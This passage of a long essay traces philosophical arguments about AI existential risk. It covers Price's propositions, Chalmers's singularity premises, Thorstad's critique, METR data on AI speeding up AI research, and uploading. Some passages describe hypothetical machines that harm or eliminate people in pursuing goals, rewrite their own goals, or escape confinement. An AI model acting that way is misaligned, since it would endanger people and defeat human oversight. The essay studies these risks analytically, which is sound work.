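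The first proposition rests on the conditions under which brains evolved. A human brain has to fit through a birth canal, survive being carried around, and run on what Price put at about 1,000 calories a day, or about 50 watts. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts has two million times as much power, and its size isn't limited by a birth canal. More power doesn't guarantee more intelligence, and Price allowed that biology might have hit some fundamental maximum. But it would be quite a coincidence if the best brain possible under those conditions were also the best possible without them.

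He illustrated the second proposition by comparing human intelligence to Mount Fuji. We have lived on this one mountain for hundreds of generations. Its height lets us dominate everything around it, and its shape is part of our sense of ourselves. The third proposition implies that the mountain may soon change shape, or that higher ones may rise beside it.

Price therefore feared more than extinction. He wasn't sure whether "we" would afterwards be ordinary humans in a world run by machines, humans with artificial additions, or something that merely regarded itself as descended from humans. Any of these would end what he called business as usual.

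The propositions don't establish that the change would be bad. To show how it might be, Price used a familiar kind of example, a furniture factory that increases its output by taking resources people need to survive. The example illustrates instrumental convergence, the fourth step of the common argument, which he presented as something people who worry about AI often say.

He relied on the common argument even more a few years later, in an interview with the Templeton World Charity Foundation. He suggested that a machine told to make a city run efficiently might find that the best method was to get rid of the people cluttering up the public spaces. By then he distinguished several ways for humanity to end. We might die out and leave nothing behind, all become partly artificial, or give way to machines that have the qualities we value in ourselves and that we might think of as our children.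 Price said that a person could reasonably worry about all of these or none of them. That view is softer than his centre's early definition of existential risk, which counted any human-made catastrophe for our species.

### What intelligence does

Many sceptics in 2013 doubted that machines would ever match humans. Some complained that nobody could say what intelligence is, so Price preferred to ask what it does, and whether machines might control their surroundings better than humans do.

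The same reply answers the view that minds and computers are fundamentally different. Even if no machine will ever write philosophy or appreciate a sunset, the furniture factory doesn't have to do either.

Price added a two-part argument, which he called a blow to the head and a blow from below. The first part is that most of what makes us intelligent happens in the brain, where scientists can inspect it. If they come to understand it, they will know how to build it, at least in principle. In the second part, Price asked sceptics how far machines could get in matching what evolution produced, from the abilities of a fish to those of an early mammal and beyond. Wherever they stopped, he asked what evolution did next that no machine could do, and he had no idea what the answer could be.

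The second argument works well against anyone who believes in a sharp barrier. It is weaker against someone who expects each step to be harder than the last, because that person can accept that every step is possible in principle and still expect the whole process to take a thousand years. Nobody can name the impossible step, but that is only modest evidence that there isn't one.

The pragmatist reply is also in tension with the essay's second proposition. Price says our biological endowment has hardly changed for many thousands of years. Our control over nature has grown enormously in that time, so most of the growth must have come from things outside individual brains, such as writing, institutions and accumulated tools. He conceded in passing that culture may play a role. If culture plays the main role, a machine as clever as a person wouldn't automatically have a civilisation's power.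 But it could read what the civilisation had written down, and wouldn't need ten thousand years to catch up.

### Concern without a probability

Price didn't share Tallinn's pessimism. He hadn't seen a strong case for it, and noted that Tallinn himself wasn't always so gloomy. But he saw "no compelling grounds for confidence" that we would survive the transition in reasonable shape, and thought that was cause for concern. The Lifeboat Foundation, which gave Tallinn an award in 2012, described the Cambridge project in similar terms: the risks were hard to assess, and with so much at stake, "that in itself seems a cause for concern".

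Taken alone, this reasoning is too broad, because we lack compelling grounds for confidence about nearly everything in the distant future. It needs an independent reason to expect an upheaval, which the three propositions are meant to supply. It also supports only a modest conclusion. Price borrowed Tallinn's comparison with seat belts, which people wear even though a crash is unlikely and a belt occasionally makes an injury worse. But we know from accident records that belts help on average, and nobody had such records for research on AI risk.

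In the Templeton interview, Price put the existential risk from AI this century at "naught to 10 percent" and gave the same range for synthetic biology. He added that, as a philosopher, he was mostly relying on people who knew more. He also called the risk "certainly non negligible", which is hard to reconcile with a range that starts at zero. The range seems to reflect how little he thought anyone could know.

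### What his earlier philosophy supplied

None of the three propositions mentions time, and a reader who thinks that time really flows and that causes always come before their effects can accept all of them. Price's pragmatism did make a difference. Asking what intelligence does is the method he had long used on "truth" and "probability", and in the Templeton interview he introduced the same reply by saying that, as a philosopher, he was a pragmatist. Others could have reached it without him, and Chalmers had already defined intelligence by behaviour in 2010, but it is reasonable to trace Price's own reply to his pragmatism.

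Price's book on time and his essay on AI can both be read as tracing something we regard as fixed to the kind of creature we are, though the essay doesn't draw this connection. In the book, he treated the direction of causation, which seems built into the world, as partly a product of where we stand. In the essay, he treated human intelligence, which seems like the natural summit, as one peak that evolution happened to produce. Anyone who has read Darwin could reach the second idea without the first. The two projects also had different aims, since Price wanted physicists to correct for the human standpoint but wanted everyone else to worry about losing it.

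In *Calling Attention to Elephants*, Price explained the link between his work on time and his concern about AI by his temperament. He listed four large things that he thought other people had failed to see: influence running backwards in time, the injustice of hereditary monarchy to royal children, the risk from AI, and cold fusion. He was most confident that monarchy deserved attention. AI risk came second, ahead of backwards influence, which he had defended for decades. He said he wasn't sure how he had acquired his taste for unpopular views.

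He wrote this more than ten years after the taxi ride, for a book in honour of a friend, so it may be tidier than the events were. But it fits the story from 1977, when he wondered for a long time whether he was missing some simple objection that the experts all knew. An experience like that makes a person slower to assume that a topic is silly because respectable people avoid it.

### Rees and the biological risks

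Rees had the strongest background in cosmology, but he worried less about AI than about engineered disease, released "by error or by terror" as he liked to put it. This is evidence against the idea that working on cosmology led people to fear AI. Under his influence the centre soon began studying synthetic biology, runaway climate change and schemes to alter the climate deliberately.

Price agreed that a man-made pandemic was quite likely, but thought most versions would kill millions without ending civilisation. He said an existential risk from biology would take something like a virus that attacks every species of grass. AI worried him more because the outcomes seemed to lie at the extremes. He liked Good's joke that an ultraintelligent machine would be worth one "mega-Keynes", a million times the worth of the economist John Maynard Keynes, though Good warned that the value could be positive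 or negative. By contrast, Price thought synthetic biology would bring many ordinary benefits, with a small chance of something terrible.

Biological risks are easier to calculate. In 2015 the centre opened a seminar series with a debate about experiments that make bird flu spread more easily between mammals. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Harvard, combined the small chance of an escape with the deaths that could follow, and estimated that a year of this work in one laboratory was equivalent to causing at least 2,000 deaths. He thought the work too dangerous even if his estimate was a thousand times too high. Derek Smith, who had worked on the original study, answered that without such research nobody could tell whether to spend millions preparing for a natural pandemic. Both sides could cite accident rates and death tolls, but nobody at the centre had such figures for a machine that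 didn't exist yet.

### The reputation trap

Early in 2012 Price told Rees that some of the topics they wanted to study were thought "a bit flakey". Rees agreed, and said this was why the project mattered. Researchers might be neglecting serious dangers for fear of looking foolish. So the founders set out to use Cambridge's reputation to make the subject more respectable, and recruited advisers such as Stephen Hawking partly for that purpose.

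Price's test case was cold fusion, the claim that nuclear reactions can release useful heat at around room temperature. Most scientists dismissed it soon after two chemists announced it in 1989. *Risk and Scientific Reputation* (Price 2022) describes a bet he made with a physicist friend in 2011. The friend backed a report of particles travelling faster than light, because a respectable team had made it. Price backed an Italian engineer, Andrea Rossi, who said he had built a cold fusion reactor. Faster-than-light particles would contradict relativity, whereas everyone agrees that atomic nuclei contain the energy Rossi claimed to be tapping. The faster-than-light result turned out to be an error caused by a badly connected optical cable.

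Price concluded that cold fusion was in a "reputation trap". Scientists who look at the evidence risk their reputations, so hardly anybody looks, and the lack of interest then seems to confirm that there is nothing to find. Wrongly ignoring a field that might supply clean energy, or warn of a catastrophe, could have very serious consequences.

His example also shows how hard it is to tell a neglected good idea from a bad one. In 2015 he described the evidence for Rossi's reactor with some enthusiasm, though he allowed for fraud or error. By 2024 he was pointing instead to a Google-funded research programme with mainly negative scientific results, and to a Japanese project to build boilers. Price acknowledged that far more fringe ideas have failed than triumphed. The trap explains why a good idea might be neglected, but a bad idea would be neglected too, so neglect is weak evidence of an idea's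 merit. AI risk got out of the trap partly because leading computer scientists began to worry about it, and cold fusion has had no comparable converts.

### How low the bar should be

By 2023 governments were discussing AI risk openly, and the journal *Nature* published an editorial telling people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". Price and Connelly criticised the editorial in *Nature and the Machines*, and Price developed the criticism in *Big bang, low bar* (2024). The title is his slogan for the safety principle that the worse a possible disaster is, the more improbable it must be before we can ignore it. He drew on the philosopher of science Heather Douglas, who argued that scientists, like drivers, are responsible for considering what happens if they are wrong.

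His main example was the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned that cold weather would damage its seals. NASA's managers said they aimed for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches. Engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman put the risk at about one in 100. Price thought we should demand a much lower risk for AI, and suggested the rate in commercial aviation, about one serious accident in ten million flights, as a very crude upper limit.

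The top of his earlier range, 10 per cent, is a million times higher than that. Price had moved from asking people to take a risk seriously enough to study it to suggesting how much risk would be acceptable, which requires weighing what we would give up by waiting. In one version of Bostrom's model of people now alive, which counts the deaths that occur during a delay, a risk of 19 per cent was acceptable. Douglas's own examples show that mistakes in either direction can do harm. A hospital treats many chest pains as possible heart attacks because a false alarm does little harm, while a court demands strong proof because a false conviction does serious harm. Research on AI risk is like the hospital's caution, but a ban on advanced AI might mean giving up a great deal, and the slogan doesn't settle whether it would be worth it.

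Price considered the objection that a low enough bar would forbid almost anything, since someone can always imagine a bigger disaster. He replied that the probabilities people claim for AI disaster are far from tiny. That is a fair answer, but it makes the argument depend on probabilities, which it did not seem to need in 2013. The argument also depends on which experts we trust. Price conceded that there were major figures on both sides, but held that those who dismiss the danger must meet a much higher standard of proof, because their mistake would be worse.

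*Nature*'s editors had also suggested that talk of all-powerful machines suits technology companies. Ball made a similar argument in 2026 in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calling the danger a story that the AI industry has imposed. Price had advised decision-makers to filter out attacks on people's motives unless those motives bear on the credibility of the advice. Sometimes they do, since a company may exaggerate the power of what it sells. But commercial motives can't explain why Price, Rees or Leslie worried about machines, because none of them was selling AI.

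When the mathematician Timothy Gowers joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety, he reasoned much as Price had. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) wrote that he was no expert, had always worried more about climate change, and didn't know how worried he ought to be. But he wanted as many people as possible to think about the risk because the stakes were so high. He also made a calculation that Price had avoided in 2013: if mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation, though it is hard to know whether they could.

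## David Chalmers's argument that machines will surpass us

David Chalmers first thought about machines designing better machines in the early 1990s, as a graduate student in Douglas Hofstadter's AI laboratory at Indiana University. The idea felt like his own, but he later supposed that he had picked it up from others. He certainly knew *Mind Children*, a 1988 book by the roboticist Hans Moravec that discusses it. In 1996, the year *The Conscious Mind* came out, he defended the idea in a television discussion with two AI researchers. A year later he found the word "singularity" on Eliezer Yudkowsky's website. He was fascinated by the thought that all of human history might converge on a single point.

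Chalmers was working on consciousness and thinking about AI in the same years, so we can't tell from the dates whether either interest led to the other. He wrote up the argument only after speaking at the 2009 Singularity Summit. By then the argument had many enthusiasts but few academic readers, and he suspected that academics had been put off because it seemed speculative.

### Three steps to superintelligence

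Chalmers used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for a superintelligence. His article of 2010 has three premises:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

If Chalmers's premises are true, there will be AI++, meaning AI far beyond human intelligence, before too long. In the premises, "before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Most people who argued that machines would surpass us expected it to happen much faster, but Chalmers chose slow dates to make the premises easier to accept. The gap between the programs of 2010 and human intelligence is no reason to doubt that human-level AI will exist by 2300.

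Each premise also has the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is something that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. Examples include a nuclear war, a shortage of energy and a ban. The definition has to be narrow, because if anything that might prevent superintelligence counted as a defeater, the conclusion would be trivially true.

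Chalmers thought that motives were the most likely obstacle to ever more intelligent machines. People might decide not to build AI, or a smarter-than-human AI might decide not to build a successor. When he raised this at West Point, the US military academy, the cadets and staff agreed that their government wouldn't try to prevent AI, because a foreign power might then build it first. His argument is compatible with humanity choosing to stop, so it isn't a forecast without an estimate of how likely that is.

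In *Introduction*, Awret (2012) recalls that he and Chalmers used the closing party of a consciousness conference in Tucson to plan a symposium on the article. The symposium drew 26 commentaries. By Chalmers's count, about four commentators wholeheartedly expected a singularity, eleven or so were sympathetic, three were mildly sceptical and about seven rejected the idea outright. Only three of those seven examined Chalmers's premises in any detail.

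### Copying a brain

The main argument for the first premise is that we could copy a brain. Every other organ of the body seems to be a machine, in the sense that its parts interact according to laws, and Chalmers saw little reason to make an exception for the brain. We should then eventually be able to emulate it, which means simulating its internal processes closely enough to roughly reproduce a person's behaviour. If intelligence is a matter of behaviour, the result would be AI.

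Some famous critics of AI can accept this argument. The physicist Roger Penrose thinks the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. But if brains can exploit such processes, engineers might learn to do so too, and the argument doesn't require AI to be an ordinary computer. Three of the commentators feared that an emulation would leave out something essential. The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield named understanding, Francis Heylighen, who works on cybernetics, named a body, and the psychiatrist Chris Nunn named culture. Chalmers answered that we could simulate the body and its surroundings as well, though this would take more resources.

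Something non-physical could block the argument only if it helped control behaviour in a way that nobody could copy. Chalmers has some sympathy with dualism, the view that consciousness goes beyond the physical. But he saw little evidence for the stronger claim that something non-physical helps control behaviour in this way, and thought only that we know too little to rule it out.

In 2012 Chalmers guessed that scientists would be able to simulate brain cells and their connections very well by 2100. He allowed another century for whatever else matters inside the brain, and another after that for the body and its environment.

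Chalmers's second argument was that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have some, should manage it much faster. In their contribution to the symposium, Shulman and Bostrom explained how observation selection effects weaken this argument. Chalmers agreed with them that octopuses are some evidence that intelligence isn't so rare, because theirs evolved separately from ours. Still, he decided to give the evolutionary argument a secondary role, which is probably the clearest case of a commentary changing his mind.

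Chalmers's second premise requires a method of making AI that people can improve to produce something more intelligent, and not every method allows this. He observed that sexual reproduction produces human-level intelligence, but that doing it better doesn't produce greater intelligence. Brain emulation, which he used to show that AI is possible, has the same limitation, because a perfect copy of a brain is only as intelligent as the original. He therefore didn't consider it the method most likely to lead beyond human-level AI. He expected emulated brains, running fast or in large numbers, to help researchers find a better method, and he thought machine learning would be easy to improve from the start.

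### Searle's objection

Chalmers is best known for separating the question of how the brain does what it does from the question of why any of this comes with experience, which he calls the hard problem. This distinction made it easy to set the hard problem aside, and in 2010 he did so by measuring intelligence entirely by what a system does. He could also refer readers to a chapter of *The Conscious Mind* that defends the possibility of AI against the standard objections. His earlier work therefore clearly contributed to his argument, although Price later reached much the same position from pragmatism.

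John Searle had argued for decades that a computer could reproduce human behaviour and still understand nothing. In a 2014 review, he used this view against Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. He wrote that superintelligent computers would have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency", so there was no real danger of their rising up to kill us. He expected the reply that behaviour is enough, and he accepted it for some purposes, such as flying aeroplanes and winning at chess. But he held that if we are worried about a malicious machine, the malice has to be real, and it can't be real without consciousness. Hibbard (2014), in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*, quoted these passages and replied that Searle was wrong because the danger lies in what the machine does.

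Hibbard seems right. Searle's argument might reassure someone who fears a machine that hates us, but Bostrom's machines don't hate anybody. A machine that counts grains of sand is dangerous if it reliably picks whatever actions lead to more counting, and a chess computer already picks winning moves without wanting to win. To show that such a machine is harmless, Searle would have needed to show that an unconscious system can't plan well enough to do much damage, and his own examples suggest that it can. Consciousness matters much more to Leslie's question of whether machines that replaced us would have lives worth living.

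### Whether the gains keep coming

Most of the difficulty lies in the third premise. It rests on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, according to which an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose a machine is 10 per cent more intelligent than its designer, and can design one that is 10 per cent more intelligent again. If this continues, the gains compound. Chalmers suggested 100 times human intelligence as a possible mark of superintelligence. Starting from a machine with an intelligence of 1, the results depend heavily on whether the gains shrink, and how fast:

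| Gain in each generation | Intelligence after 10 generations | Generations needed to reach 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, 10%, 10%, 10% … | 2.6 | 49 |
| 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% … | 1.3 | about 60 billion billion |
| 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% … | 1.2 | never |

The machines in the middle row improve without limit, but so slowly that it makes no practical difference.

How long this takes depends on how quickly each generation designs the next. At two years each, 49 generations take 98 years. If each generation also works twice as fast as the one before, they take less than four. According to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), growth becomes infinite in a finite time exactly when the design times have a finite sum and the gains have an infinite one. Even shrinking gains can meet this condition. Suppose the first design takes a year, and the *n*th takes 1/*n*^1.01 years and adds 1/*n* to the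 machine's intelligence. Then infinitely many designs fit into just over 100 years, and the gains still add up to infinity. This is physically impossible, but it shows that shrinking gains alone don't rule out an explosion, because the outcome also depends on the design times.

Chalmers's evidence for the proportionality thesis was thin. He pointed out that a fairly small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person led to a large difference in what they designed, since Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing of importance. The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that a series of ever smaller improvements will reach a limit. Chalmers replied that his definitions excluded such a series, because each machine had to beat its maker by at least a fixed amount. That is a fair defence of his logic, but it leaves open whether anybody will ever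 build such a sequence.

Chalmers acknowledged that the prospects for a singularity might depend largely on the proportionality thesis, and he was mildly disappointed that no commentator had focused on it. Judging from Awret's summary, the AI researcher Igor Aleksander at least raised the problem by suggesting that more intelligence might bring diminishing returns in design ability.

The best challenge to Good's reasoning came from a teacher in the audience at Berkeley. Suppose we taught somebody to teach better than any existing teacher. Training teachers is itself a kind of teaching, so this superteacher could produce even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Hardly anyone will believe this. Chalmers suggested that a teacher who is 10 per cent better may not have pupils who teach 10 per cent better, and that the human brain sets a limit anyway. AI may well be different,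 because engineers can redesign a machine more freely than a teacher can redesign a pupil. But then the case for an explosion depends on facts about AI as well as on Good's reasoning.

Chalmers showed that the argument can be about one particular ability, such as programming, instead of intelligence in general. It works if that ability can be used to improve itself and if other abilities we care about, such as doing science or waging war, improve with it. This is a good answer to people who deny that intelligence is a single thing. It also means the explosion could fail in another way, because programming ability might increase greatly without improving other abilities much.

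If the gains in intelligence did run out, Chalmers thought speed might make up for them. In his 2012 reply he imagined a being that could achieve in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years. A single mind would have to run about 160 million times faster than a human one just to fit five years of thinking into that second. But the project spent most of its money on factories to produce uranium and plutonium, and faster thinking wouldn't have sped up that work much.

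### Thorstad's case against an explosion

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) took up the question that the commentators had largely passed over. He granted for the sake of argument that machines may come close to human intelligence, but he doubted that they would then improve at an accelerating rate until they were many times more intelligent than we are.

He had two complaints about the Turing example. The first was that it comes from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still to be made, and we can't tell from one moment of rapid progress whether the pace will last. The second was that intelligence isn't the same as skill at design. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was, but they couldn't have designed a computer.

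Thorstad also gave reasons to expect a slowdown:

- Good ideas get harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs, and by the 2000s it led to less than one. The number of transistors on a chip went on doubling about every two years, but between 1971 and 2014 the productivity of the research behind this fell by a factor of 18.
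- One slow step can hold up the rest. If engineers could make nine-tenths of a process instantaneous and the remaining tenth stayed as it was, the whole would be only ten times faster.
- Performance has grown far more slowly than computing power. Exponential increases in computing have brought roughly steady gains in chess ratings and weather forecasts.

He also recalled a model from 1960 that projected the growth of the world's population and made it infinite by 2026.

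Some of this criticism is aimed at faster growth than Chalmers needed. Thorstad pointed out that even if intelligence doubled every two years, it would take 20 years to grow a thousandfold, which he considered too slow for an explosion. But 20 years is well within what Chalmers meant by "soon after". The point about diminishing returns is more serious, because it threatens the proportionality thesis however fast intelligence grows.

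Even so, progress can speed up while discoveries get harder, if the amount of research grows faster than the difficulty. Suppose the first doubling of ability takes 12 months, and each later doubling takes three times as much research as the last. If every doubling also lets the machines do four times as much research per month, the next two take 9 months and a little under 7, and infinitely many would fit into four years. If every doubling lets them do only twice as much, the next two take 18 and 27 months, and progress slows. The dispute is largely about which of these cases describes AI. *Rebooting the Singularity*, a reply by Tom Davidson and a co-author to Thorstad and other sceptics, includes a mathematical model of when strong growth would occur. It also defends a weaker version of the hypothesis as better supported and nearly as worrying.

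There is now some evidence, because AI systems have begun to do AI research. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined how much these systems speed up the work at one leading company. METR found that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Outsiders can't check this very well, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

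Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thought the assessment was strong evidence that AI would soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that an explosion would follow. Extra research labour had clearly helped, even without a matching increase in computing power for experiments. That counts against the more extreme views about bottlenecks, though a shortage of computing power could still slow progress later. Thorstad's complaint about Turing also applies here, because a doubling of the pace in 2026 describes only a single moment.

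### Hume, Kant and what a machine would want

If machines do surpass us, much will depend on what they value, and Chalmers connected this to an old dispute. David Hume thought that reason can't determine what anyone should want, so a perfectly rational being could have any values. Immanuel Kant thought that some values are more rational than others, and that a fully rational being would also be fully moral.

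On Hume's view, intelligence won't correct a bad choice of values. Chalmers gave the example of a machine that values scientific progress and doesn't care whether humans exist. However intelligent it became, it would have no reason to start caring, and he thought we couldn't expect to survive in the long run. On the same view, a machine with good values wouldn't reason its way out of them.

On Kant's view, a more intelligent machine might reject the values we had given it because they were irrational. We would have less control, but the result might be better than anything we had planned. An intelligence explosion could bring a "morality explosion", and the resulting machines would be "supermoral" as well as superintelligent.

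Relying on this would be unwise even if Kant was right about reason. In his orthogonality thesis, Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean only skill at planning, which may not bring the kind of rationality Kant had in mind. A moral machine might not preserve us, either. Chalmers thought there was a case that replacing humans with machines would be bad for us but good overall, at least if the value of a life depends on its intelligence and complexity, and a supermoral machine might agree. The ability to revise one's values also doesn't guarantee good ones. Awret notes that machines that can rewrite their own goals, such as those designed by the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, might decide to rid the planet of sentient biological life.

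Chalmers leaned towards Hume's view that goals are independent of reasoning, but he wasn't certain. He was confident that engineers could build at least simple systems that work this way. It wasn't obvious to him that every AI would, or that people do.

Despite this uncertainty, we have reason to try to give the first powerful machines good values. The effort is vital if Hume is right, and if Kant is right, it may be unnecessary but is unlikely to do much harm.

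### Human-based AI, and going slowly

Chalmers's first piece of advice was to build human-based AI if possible, by emulating or enhancing human brains. Such systems would start out with human values, which are flawed, but in ways we understand. He admitted that other methods might well get there first, and they have. Today's leading systems come from machine learning, and nobody has emulated a human brain.

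Failing that, he wanted AI to have values that suit us, and he saw several ways for this to go wrong. A machine that aims to fulfil human values might change them instead if that were easier. A machine that values the same things as we do might compete with us for them. When a system learns, its makers can't set its values directly, but can only reward some kinds of behaviour and hope the right values result. Even a machine with good values might produce a bad successor, for example if it had to build a powerful one quickly in an emergency.

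He also advised going slowly. Engineers could make the first systems averse to creating successors, which would give people time to study each generation before allowing the next. He recommended testing early systems in isolation from the outside world, but doubted that any such confinement would hold a superintelligence.

Two commentators proposed other safeguards. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel suggested an "AI Nanny", a slightly superhuman system that would stop anyone from building a more advanced one until we understood the risks. Chalmers worried that a nanny would be harder to build than an ordinary AI of the same intelligence, so by the time it was ready, somebody would already have a more intelligent system. Robin Hanson thought that law and contracts could protect us, much as they protect older generations from younger ones. Chalmers doubted that we would have enough to offer such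 powerful machines, or that they would have much reason to respect our laws, given how invading societies have treated indigenous ones.

Chalmers expected competition for money and military advantage to push people to ignore advice like his. METR assessed work at Anthropic in which AI helps to develop better AI. That work is close to the opposite of making machines reluctant to create successors.

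Chalmers asked for much less than Bostrom did, and he didn't put a number on the chance of disaster. McDermott had said that environmental catastrophe was a more important subject, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett had said the same of our dependence on the internet. Chalmers replied that if there was even a 1 per cent chance of a singularity within a century, perhaps a hundred people ought to be thinking hard about it. That would leave thousands to think about the internet and millions about the environment. This argument doesn't depend on there being 10³⁸ future minds, and even somebody who cares only about people now alive would find it hard to reject.

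### The forecast after sixteen years

In 2010, Chalmers wrote that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, though he thought it more likely than not by 2100. He distrusted forecasts based on faster hardware, because he believed the main obstacle was finding the right algorithms and that nobody had come close. He also doubted the inventor Ray Kurzweil's date of 2030, which relied on emulating the brain.

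In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) measured progress for METR by the length of the tasks that AI can do. They timed skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and found the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. That length was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026 the best public models had reached as much as 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and the figure was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate it would pass 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, in less than two years.

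METR's estimate of how fast time horizons are growing is more reliable than its estimates of the task lengths themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent, but errors in the human times could make the task lengths wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the current pace, an error of that size would shift the date at which AI reaches any given task length by only about four months.

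Progress is much more uneven on tasks where answers can't be checked automatically. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful, Newsroom America reports. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This is the second kind of failure that Chalmers allowed for, in which programming ability improves much faster than other abilities.

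However, Chalmers's definition of AI requires only the intelligence of an average human, and an average human couldn't do most of METR's programming tasks. By that standard, the AI he would have been surprised to see before 2040 either already exists or is very close.

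## Consciousness, uploading and what counts as survival

Chalmers left consciousness out of his argument that machines will surpass us, but had to return to it when he asked what would happen to people afterwards. Suppose everyone eventually moves into computers, and their uploaded versions keep working, trading and reporting that life is good. If computers can't be conscious, nobody is left to enjoy any of it. If they can, there may soon be far more minds than before, and a great many may suffer. The four-step argument leaves out both dangers, since machines could bring about either one while doing exactly what their makers asked.

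### Four places for humans

Chalmers saw four options for humans in a world with superior machines: extinction, isolation, inferiority and integration. In isolation, humans and machines would have little to do with each other, perhaps because one group lived in a virtual world. Chalmers thought many people would dislike missing any progress made elsewhere. Inferiority means sharing a world with machines that far outclass us. That might be tolerable if the machines cared above all about our happiness, but he thought it would make our lives much less significant. It may not even be workable, because for a machine that thought a million times faster than a person, a one-minute pause in conversation would be like a wait of nearly two years.

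Chalmers preferred integration, in which we become superintelligent ourselves and live as the machines' equals. He thought we would probably have to give up our biological brains in the long run to match the machines' speed. Uploading alone wouldn't be enough, because a perfect copy of an ordinary brain has an ordinary mind. Bostrom had asked in 1997 whether keeping up would require reorganising ourselves so thoroughly that we no longer felt human, and whether that would matter. Chalmers thought that a person could survive even a complete redesign if it happened one component at a time and each stage was psychologically continuous with the last.

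Integration doesn't remove the need to get the machines' goals right. People who upload before anybody builds superhuman AI might keep pace with it. If the machines come first, which now looks much more likely, we can join them only if they let us. Chalmers suggested that their designers might make them value our enhancement, but anyone who could reliably give a machine that goal would already have solved most of the problem of getting its goals right.

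### Replacing a brain piece by piece

In *Mind Uploading* (2014), an excerpt from his article on the singularity, Chalmers described three main forms of uploading:

- **Destructive:** technicians freeze a brain, examine it layer by layer, record its neurons and their connections, and run the result as a computer model.
- **Gradual:** tiny devices attach themselves to neurons, learn to imitate them and take their place one by one, until a computer does all the work.
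- **Nondestructive:** a scanner records the brain in enough detail and leaves it intact. Chalmers said that no such scanner was on the horizon.

Philosophers of mind have long disagreed about whether an upload would be conscious. Biological theorists think that only living things can have experiences. Functionalists think that consciousness depends on causal organisation, so a silicon system with the right structure would be conscious too. Chalmers conceded that nobody knows how silicon could produce experience, but pointed out that nobody knows how neurons do it either.

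His main argument for functionalism uses gradual uploading:

1. Devices replace a person's neurons one at a time. Each artificial neuron sends the same signals as the old one would have sent in any situation.
2. The rest of her brain therefore works as before, and her behaviour doesn't change. She goes on saying that she is conscious.
3. By the end, her consciousness has vanished suddenly, faded gradually or stayed throughout.
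4. If it vanished suddenly, then one tiny part made the difference between a full mental life and none at all, which is hard to believe.
5. If it faded, then at some stage she had lost, say, all experience of colour, but still described sunsets as she always had and believed that nothing had changed. That is hard to believe too.
6. So her consciousness probably stayed throughout, and the finished upload is conscious.

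Chalmers concluded that consciousness depends only on how a system is organised. If he is right, this answers the objection that a simulated brain wouldn't be conscious, just as a simulated rainstorm doesn't make anything wet. Wetness depends on what a thing is made of, but a simulated computer really is a computer, because being a computer depends only on organisation.

Step 5 is the most doubtful. The thought experiment guarantees that the person will say she is fine whether or not she is, so what she says can't be evidence. Someone who thinks that experience depends on biology will expect the person's experience to fade while her reports stay the same. Chalmers later granted that fading experience, though strange, isn't logically impossible. His argument therefore makes the biological view look odd but doesn't refute it.

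Biological theorists can also dispute step 1, which assumes that artificial neurons with the right signals do everything that matters for consciousness. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith suspects that some aspects of experience depend on diffuse patterns of electrical activity across the brain, and that these patterns depend on the brain's chemistry (Butlin and Lappas 2025, *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research*). Chalmers can reply that a good upload would copy those patterns too, but Godfrey-Smith doubts that conventional computers could copy them. The neuroscientist Anil Seth goes further and argues that only living things can be conscious.

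Even if the argument works, it applies only to systems organised like a brain, and it doesn't tell us which features of that organisation matter. An AI built through machine learning has a very different structure, so it could be superintelligent and experience nothing even if functionalism is true.

### BioDave and DigiDave

A conscious upload might still be a different person from the original. David Chalmers imagined a machine uploading him without harming his brain. Two conscious beings would then remember being Dave: BioDave, in the old body, and DigiDave, in a computer. It seems natural to say that BioDave is Dave and DigiDave is a copy. If the process had destroyed the brain, DigiDave would be no different, so it is hard to see how BioDave's absence could turn the copy into Dave. By this reasoning, destructive uploading kills a person and creates a digital twin.

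Chalmers considered several answers. One is that Dave survives as whichever later being is most closely related to him, which would be DigiDave only if BioDave were gone. But then whether DigiDave is Dave depends on what has happened to somebody else. Another is that both of them are Dave, but then they would have to be the same person as each other, although they soon have different thoughts and experiences.

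Chalmers thought the optimist's best reply came from Parfit, who discussed cases in which the two halves of a brain go into different bodies and both keep working. Parfit held that neither resulting person is strictly identical to the original, but that the original still has everything that matters in survival. Dave might survive in this sense as both BioDave and DigiDave. Chalmers remarked that readers of *Reasons and Persons* would recognise its strong influence on him, so the book was a source for the debates about both uploading and future generations.

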